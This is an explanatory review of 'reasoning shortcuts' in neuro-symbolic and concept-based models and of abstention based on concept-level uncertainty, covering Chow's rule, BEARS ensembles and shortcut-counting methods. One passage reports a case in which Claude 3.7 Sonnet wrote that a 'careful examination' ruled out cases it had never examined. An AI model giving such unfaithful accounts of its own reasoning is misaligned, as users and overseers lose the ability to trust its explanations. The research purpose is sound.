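# Abstention in language models that rely on shortcuts: detection through concept-level uncertainty

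## Right answers for wrong reasons, and what it means to abstain

A machine-learning model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. It may then score well on familiar test data, and the fault appears only when conditions change. One proposed safeguard is to measure how sure the model is of the intermediate concepts behind its answer, and to have it decline to answer when they look unreliable. The best-developed theory and experiments concern small models that combine a neural network with logical rules. It is an open question how far they apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

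The usual example is a self-driving car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in dashcam images and decides whether the car may go. A neural network first predicts whether the image contains a pedestrian, a red light or a green light. A fixed rule then turns these predictions into an action: if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop. The model is trained only on images and correct actions, without labels for the pedestrians or lights. Suppose the network learns to predict "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. The car still stops for both, because the rule treats them the same way, so the confusion does not lower accuracy. More data of the same kind would not help, since the faulty model would get a perfect score even on a training set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians.

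Now suppose the rule changes so that, in an emergency, the car may cross a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road. Given an image of a person, the faulty model predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. An engineer could have found this error under the old rule by checking why the car had stopped for the person, because the model had predicted a red light that was not there.

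"Pedestrian present" is a *concept*, a human-readable property that a model infers from its input and uses to reach an answer. The driving model is *neuro-symbolic*, meaning that a neural network predicts the concepts and logical rules turn them into an answer. A *concept-based model* also predicts concepts first, but it usually learns from data how to turn them into an answer.

A *shortcut* is any cue or rule that gives right answers on familiar data without being the intended reason for them. A model can rely on shortcuts without using explicit concepts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews how language models come to rely on quirks of their training sets. For example, a model that should judge whether two sentences contradict each other may just look for the word "not". This shortcut can fail on an *out-of-distribution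 input*, one unlike the training data, such as a pair of sentences that contains "not" but no contradiction. If the model answers wrongly and gives no warning, hedge or refusal, that is a *silent failure*, as when the car drives towards the pedestrian without alerting anyone.

### Three meanings of "reasoning shortcut"

Researchers use the phrase "reasoning shortcut" for three different faults, and a method that catches one of them may miss the others.

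In neuro-symbolic work, being "right for the wrong reasons" means reaching the right answer through concepts that carry the wrong meaning. When the model also learns its final rule, the concepts and the rule can go wrong together. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model must say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It can learn to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. If the training set leaves out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, this procedure gets every remaining pair right. On the missing pairs it returns −1, which is not a possible answer.

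In question answering, a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason by skipping a step. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied "multi-hop" questions, which require a reader to combine facts from two documents. One question asks what title the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote by the football statistics body IFFHS. The reader is meant to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then look up his title. But only one passage in the supplied text mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a model can match those keywords and copy out "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 such questions at random and found that 26 allowed this kind of shortcut. A model can also skip a step when it relies on facts recalled from training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting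 Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that if two names often occur together, a model can link them directly without using the fact that connects them.

The third usage concerns the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, often called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unjustified leaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered *n* = 1. For larger values, it tried a single set of numbers with *n* = 2, found that they did not satisfy the equation, and wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, although it had made no such examination.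 In a separate chat, the same model classed this step as an obviously invalid deduction.

These faults call for different detectors. Doubt about what "red light" means can expose the car's error. It would not help with the Schmeichel question, where the model may understand both "father" and "vote" but never use "father". Marconato and colleagues suspect that skipped steps are related to the case in which a model learns a wrong rule over correct concepts, but they leave the connection open. The theory covers only wrongly grounded concepts, so "reasoning shortcut" is best kept for those. "Skipped step" is a plainer name for the fault in question answering, and "unjustified leap" for the one in written proofs.

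### Where a language model keeps its concepts

To measure doubt about concepts, one first has to find them, and language models differ a good deal in how easy that is.

Some language models have an explicit concept layer. For example, a model might read a restaurant review, score the food, service and price, and compute an overall rating from those three scores. An engineer can read off each score and the model's confidence in it. This design is the closest to the driving model, so the theory should transfer to it most easily.

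Other language models write down their concepts. Given a picture and a question, such a model might list the objects in the picture and then write a short program that computes the answer from the list. The symbols are open to inspection but can still be wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Stein and others on "symbol hallucinations", in which a model invents poorly grounded symbols and its program still reaches high accuracy. They call this the counterpart of a reasoning shortcut for prompted models, though the theory is more complicated because the ambiguity does not come from a fixed rule that someone can write down and analyse.

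An ordinary chatbot has neither a concept layer nor a program to inspect, so an investigator has to infer its concepts from its behaviour across related questions or from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to an answer. Both methods require the investigator to guess which concepts the model uses before estimating its uncertainty about them.

Nobody has yet established whether large pretrained models suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Marconato and colleagues are somewhat optimistic, because training on a huge variety of material should force a model to keep elementary concepts such as colour and shape apart. But they also cite evidence that models that handle both images and text can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. They think the existing theory will need to be extended before it applies to such models.

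### When a shortcut does no harm

A model need not abstain every time it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is *justified* if it still leads to the right answer for the case and the rule at hand. Under the original traffic rule, the car's confusion of pedestrians with red lights is justified. Marconato and colleagues state that reasoning shortcuts are not a problem when a user wants only accurate answers that obey the rules. For example, a car that must stop for any obstacle doesn't need to know what kind of obstacle it is.

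Suppose the car meets 1,000 scenes, 400 of which contain a pedestrian or a red light. Under the original rule, the faulty model acts correctly in all 1,000. If it abstained whenever its answer depended on the two concepts it confuses, it would lose 400 correct decisions and prevent no errors. If the emergency rule applies to 20 of those 400 scenes, the confusion can change the action only in those 20, so the model would need to abstain on just 2% of all decisions. Excessive caution would also lose correct answers on real data. A system that declined every question with a keyword bypass, such as the Schmeichel question, would have left more than half of Jiang and Bansal's sample unanswered, although the bypass leads to the right answer.

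Whether a shortcut is justified depends on the rule and the case as well as on the model. One way to check is to work out the answer under each meaning of a concept that fits the training data. If the model's "red light" concept might mean either a red light or a pedestrian, the original rule gives "stop" under both meanings, so the uncertainty is harmless. Under the emergency rule, the two meanings lead to different actions, so the model should abstain. Listing the possible meanings is the hard part of this check.

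### Three reasons to decline

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one cannot justify the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats it as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to a tentative answer with a disclaimer. In the survey's framework, a system should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if the model has too little confidence in its response, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. Each condition has its own score and threshold, and the system should abstain if any score falls below its threshold.

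None of the three scores looks at how the model arrived at its response. Leaving aside refusals on grounds of values, that makes it necessary to keep three situations apart:

- The question has no answer that anyone could give from the information available. "What colour is my neighbour's car?" is an example.
- The question has an answer and the model lacks the knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays to illustrate this: no pattern allows a model to work out a stranger's date of birth, so a model that never learned it can only guess.
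- The question has an answer, the model produces one, quite possibly the correct one, and the reason behind it is unsound. The Putnam solution belongs here, and so does the car.

A model that abstains over a shortcut does so only because its reason is unsound, even if its answer is correct. Standard tests are worst at rewarding this kind of abstention. A test that poses unanswerable questions can count each refusal as a success, but a test that scores only answers penalizes a model for withholding a correct answer it cannot support.

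### Chow's rule

Under a classic rule that goes back to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, a model should answer only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of abstaining. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*. If the model's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the model should answer when 1 − *p* < *c*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case *c* = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The model should answer at any probability above the threshold, no matter how far above.

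A model that can abstain is evaluated by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 800 questions out of 1,000 and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

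Chow's rule also underlies a proposal for marking language models' tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; later published in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) suggests stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, shows that this is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so guessing is always the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that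 the 2025 paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of only 10%.

Shortcuts raise a deeper difficulty with the probability *p*. Chow's rule is optimal only when probabilities are calibrated, as *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) notes before adjusting its own confidence estimates. *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which a model assigns 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure departures from this with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and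 average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2.

On familiar data, the faulty driving model passes this check. It predicts "stop" with near-total confidence and is always right, so its calibration error is close to zero. By Chow's rule, it should answer. Once the emergency rule applies, it predicts "go" with the same confidence in front of a pedestrian, and no amount of calibration on the familiar data would have revealed this risk. For Chow's rule to work here, *p* has to account for the chance that the model's "red light" concept does not match the meaning of "red light" in the driving rules.

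This is why it helps to look at *concept-level uncertainty*, which is how unsure a model is about the concepts behind its answer rather than the answer itself. The ideal is *shortcut awareness*, meaning low confidence in the concepts that a shortcut affects and high confidence in the rest. A shortcut-aware version of the driving model would still mix up pedestrians and red lights, but it would have low confidence in both and high confidence in green lights, so a user would know which of its concept predictions to distrust. Neuro-symbolic models do not behave this way by default. According to Marconato and colleagues, they tend to be very confident even about concepts that they have grounded badly.

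## What theory says about detecting a shortcut

The theory of reasoning shortcuts mostly concerns neuro-symbolic models in which a person writes the final rule and a network learns the concepts. For these models, the theory gives the exact conditions under which a concept can have the wrong meaning without lowering accuracy. The same mathematics describes the kind of uncertainty that would reveal the error, and leads to a test for when to abstain.

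### The formal model

Every input has true values for a set of concepts, written *g*. In a simplified driving example without green lights, *g* records whether a scene contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. It has four possible values: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. The network predicts these values from the image, and its predictions are written *c* (in the previous section, *c* was the cost of abstaining). A rule, written β, then turns concepts into an answer. The original traffic rule gives "go" for neither and "stop" for the other three.

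The training data contain images and correct actions but no concepts, so nothing forces *c* to equal *g*. A map α takes each combination of true concepts to the concepts that the network predicts for it. If the network has learned the intended meanings, α is the identity, which leaves every combination unchanged. For the faulty car, α sends all three "stop" combinations to "red light only".

A reasoning shortcut is a map α that differs from the identity but satisfies β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to count the shortcuts in a task, by going through every possible map and keeping those that give the right answer on all the training data.

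For the car, a map can send each of the four combinations to any of the four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 maps. A map that fits the original rule must send "neither" to itself, because no other combination gives "go". It can send each of the three "stop" combinations to any of those three. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit. One is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The number of possible maps grows very fast with the number of concepts, to about 17 million for three yes-or-no concepts and about 18 billion billion for four.

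### Why accuracy and confidence cannot expose a shortcut

As the previous section showed, accuracy on familiar data cannot distinguish a shortcut model from a correct one. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues state the general result that a model reaches the best possible training score exactly when its probabilities for the answers match the true ones on the training distribution. All 27 maps for the car meet this condition.

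Confidence in the answer doesn't reveal the shortcut either. A probabilistic neuro-symbolic model computes the probability of "stop" by adding the probabilities of all combinations of concepts for which the rule gives "stop". The sum is 1 whether the network is certain of "red light only" or of "pedestrian only". Any measure that uses only answers and their probabilities on familiar data, such as calibration error or selective risk, is therefore the same for the faulty model as for the correct one.

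Perfect accuracy also doesn't limit how bad the concepts can be. Log loss is a penalty that grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in something false. According to a theorem by Yang and others, covered in the overview, if several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough, its log loss can be zero on the answers and unlimited on the concepts.

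These theorems show that training can end in a shortcut, but not how often it does. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives one example. A model is shown two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and must determine whether the digits differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 leaves all the answers unchanged. In all 20 training runs the model learned to answer correctly, but in 11 it had swapped the digits. The task is tiny, but it shows that when two maps fit equally well, training may do no better than chance at finding the right one.

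### Four causes

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Changing any of them can remove some shortcuts.

The rule that turns concepts into an answer matters most. Suppose a task has two concepts, each 0 or 1, and the answer is twice the first plus the second. The four combinations give four different answers (0, 1, 2 and 3), so a model that answers correctly must have the right concepts. If the answer is instead whether at least one concept is 1, three combinations give the same answer, and the model can confuse them and still answer correctly. The traffic rule has this second form.

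Training data can rule out shortcuts that the rule alone allows. In an example from the overview, a model learns to add handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1, and still get both right. A third training sum, 5 + 5 = 10, forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4, because 4 + 5 = 9. A fourth, 3 + 5 = 8, forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2. Gaps in the data leave more shortcuts possible. If the car never saw a scene with both a red light and a pedestrian, a map could send that combination anywhere, and the number of maps that fit would rise from 27 to 36.

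Engineers can add requirements to the training objective besides correct answers, such as having the model reconstruct the image from its concepts. A model that calls pedestrians and red lights by the same name would fail this requirement because its concepts don't record which one was there, but a model that swaps the two names would pass. Of the car's 26 shortcuts, the requirement would remove the 21 that merge different combinations and leave the 5 that only rearrange them.

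A network's architecture restricts which maps it can learn. When the task is to compare two digits, 16 of the 256 maps fit, so there are 15 shortcuts. If the same network has to read each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. If that network's task is instead to add the digits, there are no shortcuts, provided the data cover all the sums.

Reducing the count to zero also rules out shortcuts in networks that spread their probability over several combinations. For standard probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues report that if no single map is a shortcut, no mixture of maps is one either. A model with a perfect training score must then have learned the intended concepts, so there are no shortcuts for concept-level abstention to detect. But reaching zero may require expensive concept labels or extra tasks that use the same concepts.

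### Awareness as a mixture of maps

When shortcuts remain, the model can at least have low confidence in the concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for a shortcut-aware model: its confidence should follow the pattern described in the previous section, its answers should stay accurate, and it should not need costly concept labels.

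A mixture of maps can meet all three. Each map that fits the training data gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a combination is the total weight of the maps that lead to it. Every map in the mixture gives the right answer on familiar data, so the mixture does too. Its confidence in a concept is high where the maps agree and low where they disagree.

To choose the weights, Marconato and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Among all the models that answer perfectly, they aim to find the one with the highest entropy over concepts given the true concepts. Because its answers must stay perfect, the model has to put all its probability on a single combination of concepts when only that combination gives the right answer.

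This differs from making a model less confident about every concept. A method called smoothing, for instance, prevents the network from ever being certain of a concept. It would lower confidence in well-learned and badly learned concepts alike, so a user could not tell which to distrust.

The argument rests on two assumptions. *Invertibility* means that each image has only one possible set of true concepts, which a good enough network could recover. This assumption fails if a parked van might be hiding a pedestrian. Even a perfect network would then be unsure, so high entropy could come from the blocked view rather than a shortcut. *Determinism* means that the true concepts allow only one answer. It fails if, for example, drivers in the training data sometimes stop and sometimes go in identical scenes. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that without determinism, some of the best-scoring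 models may not be mixtures of fitting maps, so a search through such mixtures could miss them.

Computing entropy given the true concepts requires knowing those concepts. The BEARS paper uses disagreement between trained networks in place of the missing labels. It proves that, under the two assumptions, a large enough group of networks can reach the same maximum if each network fits the data and together they disagree as much as possible about concepts.

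### The driving example in numbers

Marconato and colleagues illustrate awareness with two maps that both fit the original rule. Under one, called here the red-light map, the network predicts "red light only" for every scene with a red light, a pedestrian or both, so it mislabels a scene with a pedestrian and no red light. Under the other, the pedestrian map, it predicts "pedestrian only" for all of those scenes.

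If the two maps are mixed half and half, the model gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each, so its concept entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Both combinations mean "stop" under the original rule, so the probability of "stop" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which leaves no uncertainty about the action.

Under the emergency rule, the car may go if there is no pedestrian. We assume that a switch signals the emergency, so the car does not have to infer it from the image. With the red-light map alone, the model predicts that there is no pedestrian and outputs "go" with certainty. With the mixture, it gives "go" and "stop" a probability of 0.5 each. This is below the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example of Chow's rule, so the model abstains.

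### A test for abstention

The example suggests a general test: the model applies the current rule to every concept combination that the fitting maps allow for an input, and abstains only if the answers differ. High concept entropy alone is a poor trigger, because it would make the car abstain at every pedestrian even under the original rule.

If the test compares every map that fits the training data, any answer they all agree on must be right, because the identity always fits and gives the right answer. This holds even for combinations that never appeared in training. Nothing in the data constrains the maps there, so they will usually disagree and the model will abstain.

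The table applies the test to the four kinds of scene in an emergency, using the red-light map and the pedestrian map.

| Scene | Red-light map | Pedestrian map | Right answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | stop | go | abstain |
| Pedestrian only | go | stop | stop | abstain |
| Both | go | stop | stop | abstain |

In the second row, the car could safely cross the red light, but the model abstains because it cannot distinguish this scene from one with a pedestrian. Suppose that of 20 emergency scenes, 15 have only a red light and 5 have a pedestrian. The red-light map alone would output "go" in all 20 and be wrong in 5. The test abstains in all 20, which prevents 5 errors but gives up 15 correct answers. If all errors are equally bad, abstaining is worthwhile only when an abstention is less than a quarter as bad as an error. That condition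 seems easy to meet when the error is hitting a pedestrian, but it might not hold for a model that sorts restaurant reviews.

The 50/50 split comes from weighting two maps equally and doesn't reflect how often pedestrians appear. If all 27 maps were weighted equally, each of the three "stop" combinations would have a probability of one third in the pedestrian scene. Concept entropy would rise to about 1.58 bits, and the emergency rule would give "stop" a probability of two thirds. With a threshold of 0.6, a model using this mixture would answer "stop", while one using the 50/50 mixture would abstain. Abstaining whenever the maps disagree is safer than treating the mixture's probabilities as real frequencies.

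### Why concepts cannot be treated as independent

Most neuro-symbolic systems predict each concept separately and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of a combination. This makes the calculations much faster, but van Krieken and colleagues proved that it also prevents a model from being shortcut-aware in all but very limited cases.

To express the half-and-half mixture in the driving example, the model has to give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying these gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including "neither". The rule says "go" for "neither", so the probability of "stop" drops from 1 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the car would abstain in front of a pedestrian under the original rule, where its doubt should have been harmless. Training would also push the model away from this state, since becoming certain of either concept would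 bring "stop" back to 1. The aware mixture requires that if there is no red light, there must be a pedestrian, and a model that treats the concepts as independent cannot represent that link.

The theorem makes this precise with *confusion sets*. A scene's confusion set contains every combination of concept values that the candidate maps assign to it. An independent model can be aware of those maps only if each confusion set keeps some concepts fixed and includes every combination of values for the others, and all the resulting combinations give the right answer. The pedestrian scene fails this condition. Its confusion set contains "red light only" and "pedestrian only", so neither concept is fixed. The set would therefore have to include every combination of the two concepts, but "neither" gives the wrong answer.

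A model that treats concepts as independent can still be uncertain in useful ways. For example, it could be certain of a red light and undecided about the pedestrian. It would then split its probability between "red light only" and "both", and would still stop under the original rule. In an emergency, the two combinations give different answers, so the model would correctly abstain. But it would also report complete confidence in a red light that is not there, which would mislead a user who relied on that report.

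An independent model can represent every possible weighting of the maps only if the confusion sets are even simpler, each with one member or with two members that differ in a single concept. A rule that ignores one of two concepts meets this condition, because the data determine the other concept but give no information about the ignored one. Van Krieken and colleagues do not consider such rules meaningful in practice.

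Faronius and Dos Martires argued that independence is not a problem, based on a task in which it worked well. In the task, two handwritten digits stand for traffic lights, and the answer is whether at least one is 0. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts when the same network reads both digits. The answer is "no" only for a pair of 1s, so the network learns from those pairs what a 1 looks like, and then learns from the mixed pairs to recognize a 0. Independence does no harm in this task because there is no ambiguity to represent.

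One way around the theorem is to average several independent models. If one model assigns probability 1 to "red light only" and another assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian only", their average gives each of those combinations 0.5 and "neither" 0. BEARS uses this approach. A later method, NeSyDM, instead builds up its concept predictions in steps so that each can depend on the others.

Flexibility alone does not make a model shortcut-aware. On a task that compares two digits, van Krieken and colleagues trained a network that predicts the whole combination of concepts at once. With the usual training objective, its concept calibration error was 45%. An objective that rewards spreading probability evenly over all the combinations consistent with the answer reduced this to 7%, with answer accuracy still at 99.7%. But on the traffic-light task, which has no shortcuts, the same network and objective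 got only 76% of the concepts right, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary independent model. The objective encourages uncertainty among all combinations that give the right answer, even when other training examples already show which one is correct. A model trained this way could therefore abstain unnecessarily.

### When the model learns the rule too

So far the rule has been fixed, but many concept-based models learn it from data, and then both α and β can be wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *joint reasoning shortcut* for a learned pair of α and β that gives the right answers on the training data but lacks the intended meaning.

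Some differences from the intended pair are harmless. If a model uses "1" to mean "no pedestrian" and its learned rule takes this into account, someone can rename the concept without losing anything. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a model as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and relabelling, and its rule makes up for those changes. Any other pair of concepts and rule that fits the training data is a joint shortcut.

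The digit-parity model from the previous section, which reduces each digit to 0 or 1 and then subtracts, has a joint shortcut. On a pair missing from training, such as 2 and 7, it computes 0 − 1 and returns −1, an invalid answer that a programmer could catch. But the training data don't constrain what the rule does with 0 followed by 1, so a different learned rule could fit the data just as well and return "even", a valid but wrong answer that would pass without warning.

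Learning the rule greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. They also prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts made up of one definite map and one definite rule, every model with a perfect training score has the intended meaning. This result requires the same two assumptions as before, and a final step that never becomes more confident when probability is spread over concepts that lead to different answers.

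Concept labels help less here, because they correct α and may leave β wrong. If two concepts almost always occur together, the learned rule can use either one, even if the model recognizes both perfectly. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a model for the digit-parity task on the pairs missing from training. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.01 without extra labels and 0.40 with labels for every concept. It reached 0.97 only when the final step was also trained on the correct answer for each set of true concepts.

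When the rule is learned, the abstention test also has to compare whole pairs of map and rule, rather than just pass each possible reading of the concepts through a fixed rule. On 2 and 7, the intended pair gives "odd" and the subtraction pair gives −1, so the model should abstain. The test still works in principle, but there are far more candidates to compare, and there is no written rule from which to list them.

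### Finding the ambiguity before training

If the rule is explicit, one can look for shortcuts without training a model. The tool countrss, described in the 2026 overview, builds a logical formula whose solutions are the fitting maps, then estimates how many there are. This requires assuming that the network handles different concepts separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large.

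*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino) instead tests whether any shortcut exists. Its program excludes the intended map and searches for another that satisfies all the constraints. Any such map is a shortcut, and if a complete search finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the kinds of map considered.

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means that a shortcut is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly establish the absence of shortcuts in every task. Counting shortcuts is harder still. A simple check, such as swapping each pair of concepts in turn to see whether the constraints still hold, can miss a shortcut. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each is one more than the last, counting from 2 back round to 0. Every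 swap breaks the constraint, but shifting all three values by one satisfies it.

On small problems, the search takes less than a second. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight benchmark tasks, first allowing any map and then only those that give each output a different concept. For one digit-addition task, this restriction reduced the number of shortcuts from two to zero. For BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the driving example, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 alternative maps even with the restriction. That test used only a few artificial examples, so the full training set might rule out many of those maps.

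The surviving maps also show which concepts to distrust and which labels to collect. Takemura and colleagues define the *disagreement set* as the outputs to which different valid maps assign different meanings. In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one maps satisfy these constraints, and all four outputs are in the disagreement set. Learning that the first output means 0 rules out six of the maps, and then learning that the second means 1 leaves only the intended one. Two labels are enough here, but in the worst case a task may need a label for every output in the disagreement set.

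A single model can become shortcut-aware even after training. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, treat shortcuts as symmetries of the rule, meaning ways to relabel the concepts without changing any answer. Their method applies each relabelling to the model's prediction and averages the results. In the driving example, swapping the names "red light" and "pedestrian" changes no answer under the original rule. If the model predicts "red light only", averaging this with its swapped version gives the half-and-half mixture of "red light only" and "pedestrian only". A prediction of "neither" stays the same, so the model remains certain of it.

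Averaging leaves answer accuracy unchanged and needs only one run of the network. But it is exact only if the symmetry holds in the data as well as in the rule. If training on a second task had taught the model to tell pedestrians from red lights, swapping the two names would no longer fit the data, and averaging would make the model uncertain about two concepts it had learned correctly.

### When every model shares the same shortcut

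Methods that look for disagreement between trained models may miss a shortcut that all the models have learned, because the models will agree with one another.

This cannot happen with the complete set of fitting maps. Marconato and colleagues point out that the set always includes the intended map, and every shortcut by definition differs from it for at least one combination. But a group of trained networks is only a sample from this set, and the sample may not include the intended map. The driving example doesn't include it, and detection works there only because the red-light map and the pedestrian map happen to make different mistakes. If both networks had learned the red-light map, they would have agreed on "go" in front of the pedestrian.

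This is more likely when training strongly favours one shortcut. In the digit-comparison experiment, 11 of 20 runs learned the swap. At that rate, five separately trained networks would all learn it about 5% of the time. If training led to the same shortcut in 95% of runs, all five would share it 77% of the time, and ten networks would all share it 60% of the time. Such a strong preference is plausible, since Bortolotti and colleagues found that concept-based models tend to merge concepts and learn simpler rules than the intended ones. The 2026 overview warns that agreement between models does not prove that a task has no shortcuts.

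BEARS tries to avoid this by rewarding its networks for disagreeing about concepts while still answering correctly. This is better than repeating the same training and relying on chance for variety, but the proof assumes that the group is large enough and that training finds the maximum. Methods that work from the rule avoid a biased sample because they can find an alternative map that no network has learned. But they need a rule that someone can write down, which is a serious limitation for language models.

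Neither approach resolves a harder version of the objection. If every pedestrian in the training images were on a zebra crossing, and every crossing had a pedestrian on it, a network that detects crossings would predict "pedestrian" correctly in every training image. Its α would be the identity, so it would have no reasoning shortcut by the definition above. Yet it would miss someone who crossed elsewhere, and the car could drive on even under the original rule.

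The 2023 theory excludes this case by assuming that features of an image that do not affect the answer, such as its background or style, vary independently of the true concepts. Real data often break that assumption. A crossing detector and a pedestrian detector agree on all the training images, so rewarding disagreement on those images would not help. Searching the rule would not help either, since it contains no concept of a crossing. Exposing the error would require images in which pedestrians and crossings appear separately. Even without labels, such images could make the two detectors disagree, but only if at least one network in the group had learned to detect pedestrians.

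## Experiments on models with explicit concepts

A mixture of maps can reveal a shortcut only if the networks that supply the maps differ, and ordinary training does nothing to make them differ. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS, a method for making them differ. The experiments that followed have covered other kinds of network, models that learn their own rule, and several ways of responding to an uncertain concept. All the models tested are small image models with an explicit concept layer. Language models are used only to supply concept labels.

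### How BEARS works

BEARS replaces the single network that predicts concepts with a group of networks and trains them one at a time:

1. The first network learns from images and correct answers in the usual way.
2. The next network learns from the same data, but its training objective also rewards it for predicting different concepts from the rest of the group. In some tasks, a further term rewards it for being uncertain about concepts.
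3. The new network joins the group, and step 2 repeats until the group has the planned size.
4. To make a prediction, BEARS averages the networks' concept probabilities, giving each network the same weight.

The reward for disagreement uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. BEARS compares the new network's concept probabilities with the average for the whole group, including the new network. Suppose the first driving network is certain that a pedestrian is "red light only". If the second network makes the same prediction, the average matches it and the divergence is 0. If the second is certain of "pedestrian only", the average gives each of the two predictions a probability of 0.5, and the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for a second network. A prediction of "neither" would also give 1 bit, but it leads to the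 wrong action, so the accuracy part of the objective penalizes it.

When the reward for disagreement was too small, the networks tended to settle on the same shortcut, and when it was too large, they differed but could get answers wrong. Marconato and colleagues chose the balance between accuracy and disagreement by looking at the answers and at disagreement within the group, neither of which requires concept labels. They used five networks for most tasks and 20 for driving images. These sizes are a practical compromise, because in theory a group may need as many networks as there are fitting maps.

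### Results on handwritten digits

The experiments covered three neuro-symbolic architectures and four datasets, with results averaged over five training runs. DeepProbLog calculates the exact probability of each answer from the concept probabilities. The Semantic Loss model adds a training penalty for predictions that break the rule, and a small extra network computes its answer in the digit tasks. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Two datasets involve adding handwritten digits, one involves geometric shapes, and one consists of dashcam images.

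The clearest results come from MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4. The training data contain four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can fit the first two only by reading 0 and 1 correctly. It can fit the other two by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, by reading them as 3, 2 and 3, or by reading them as 4, 1 and 2.

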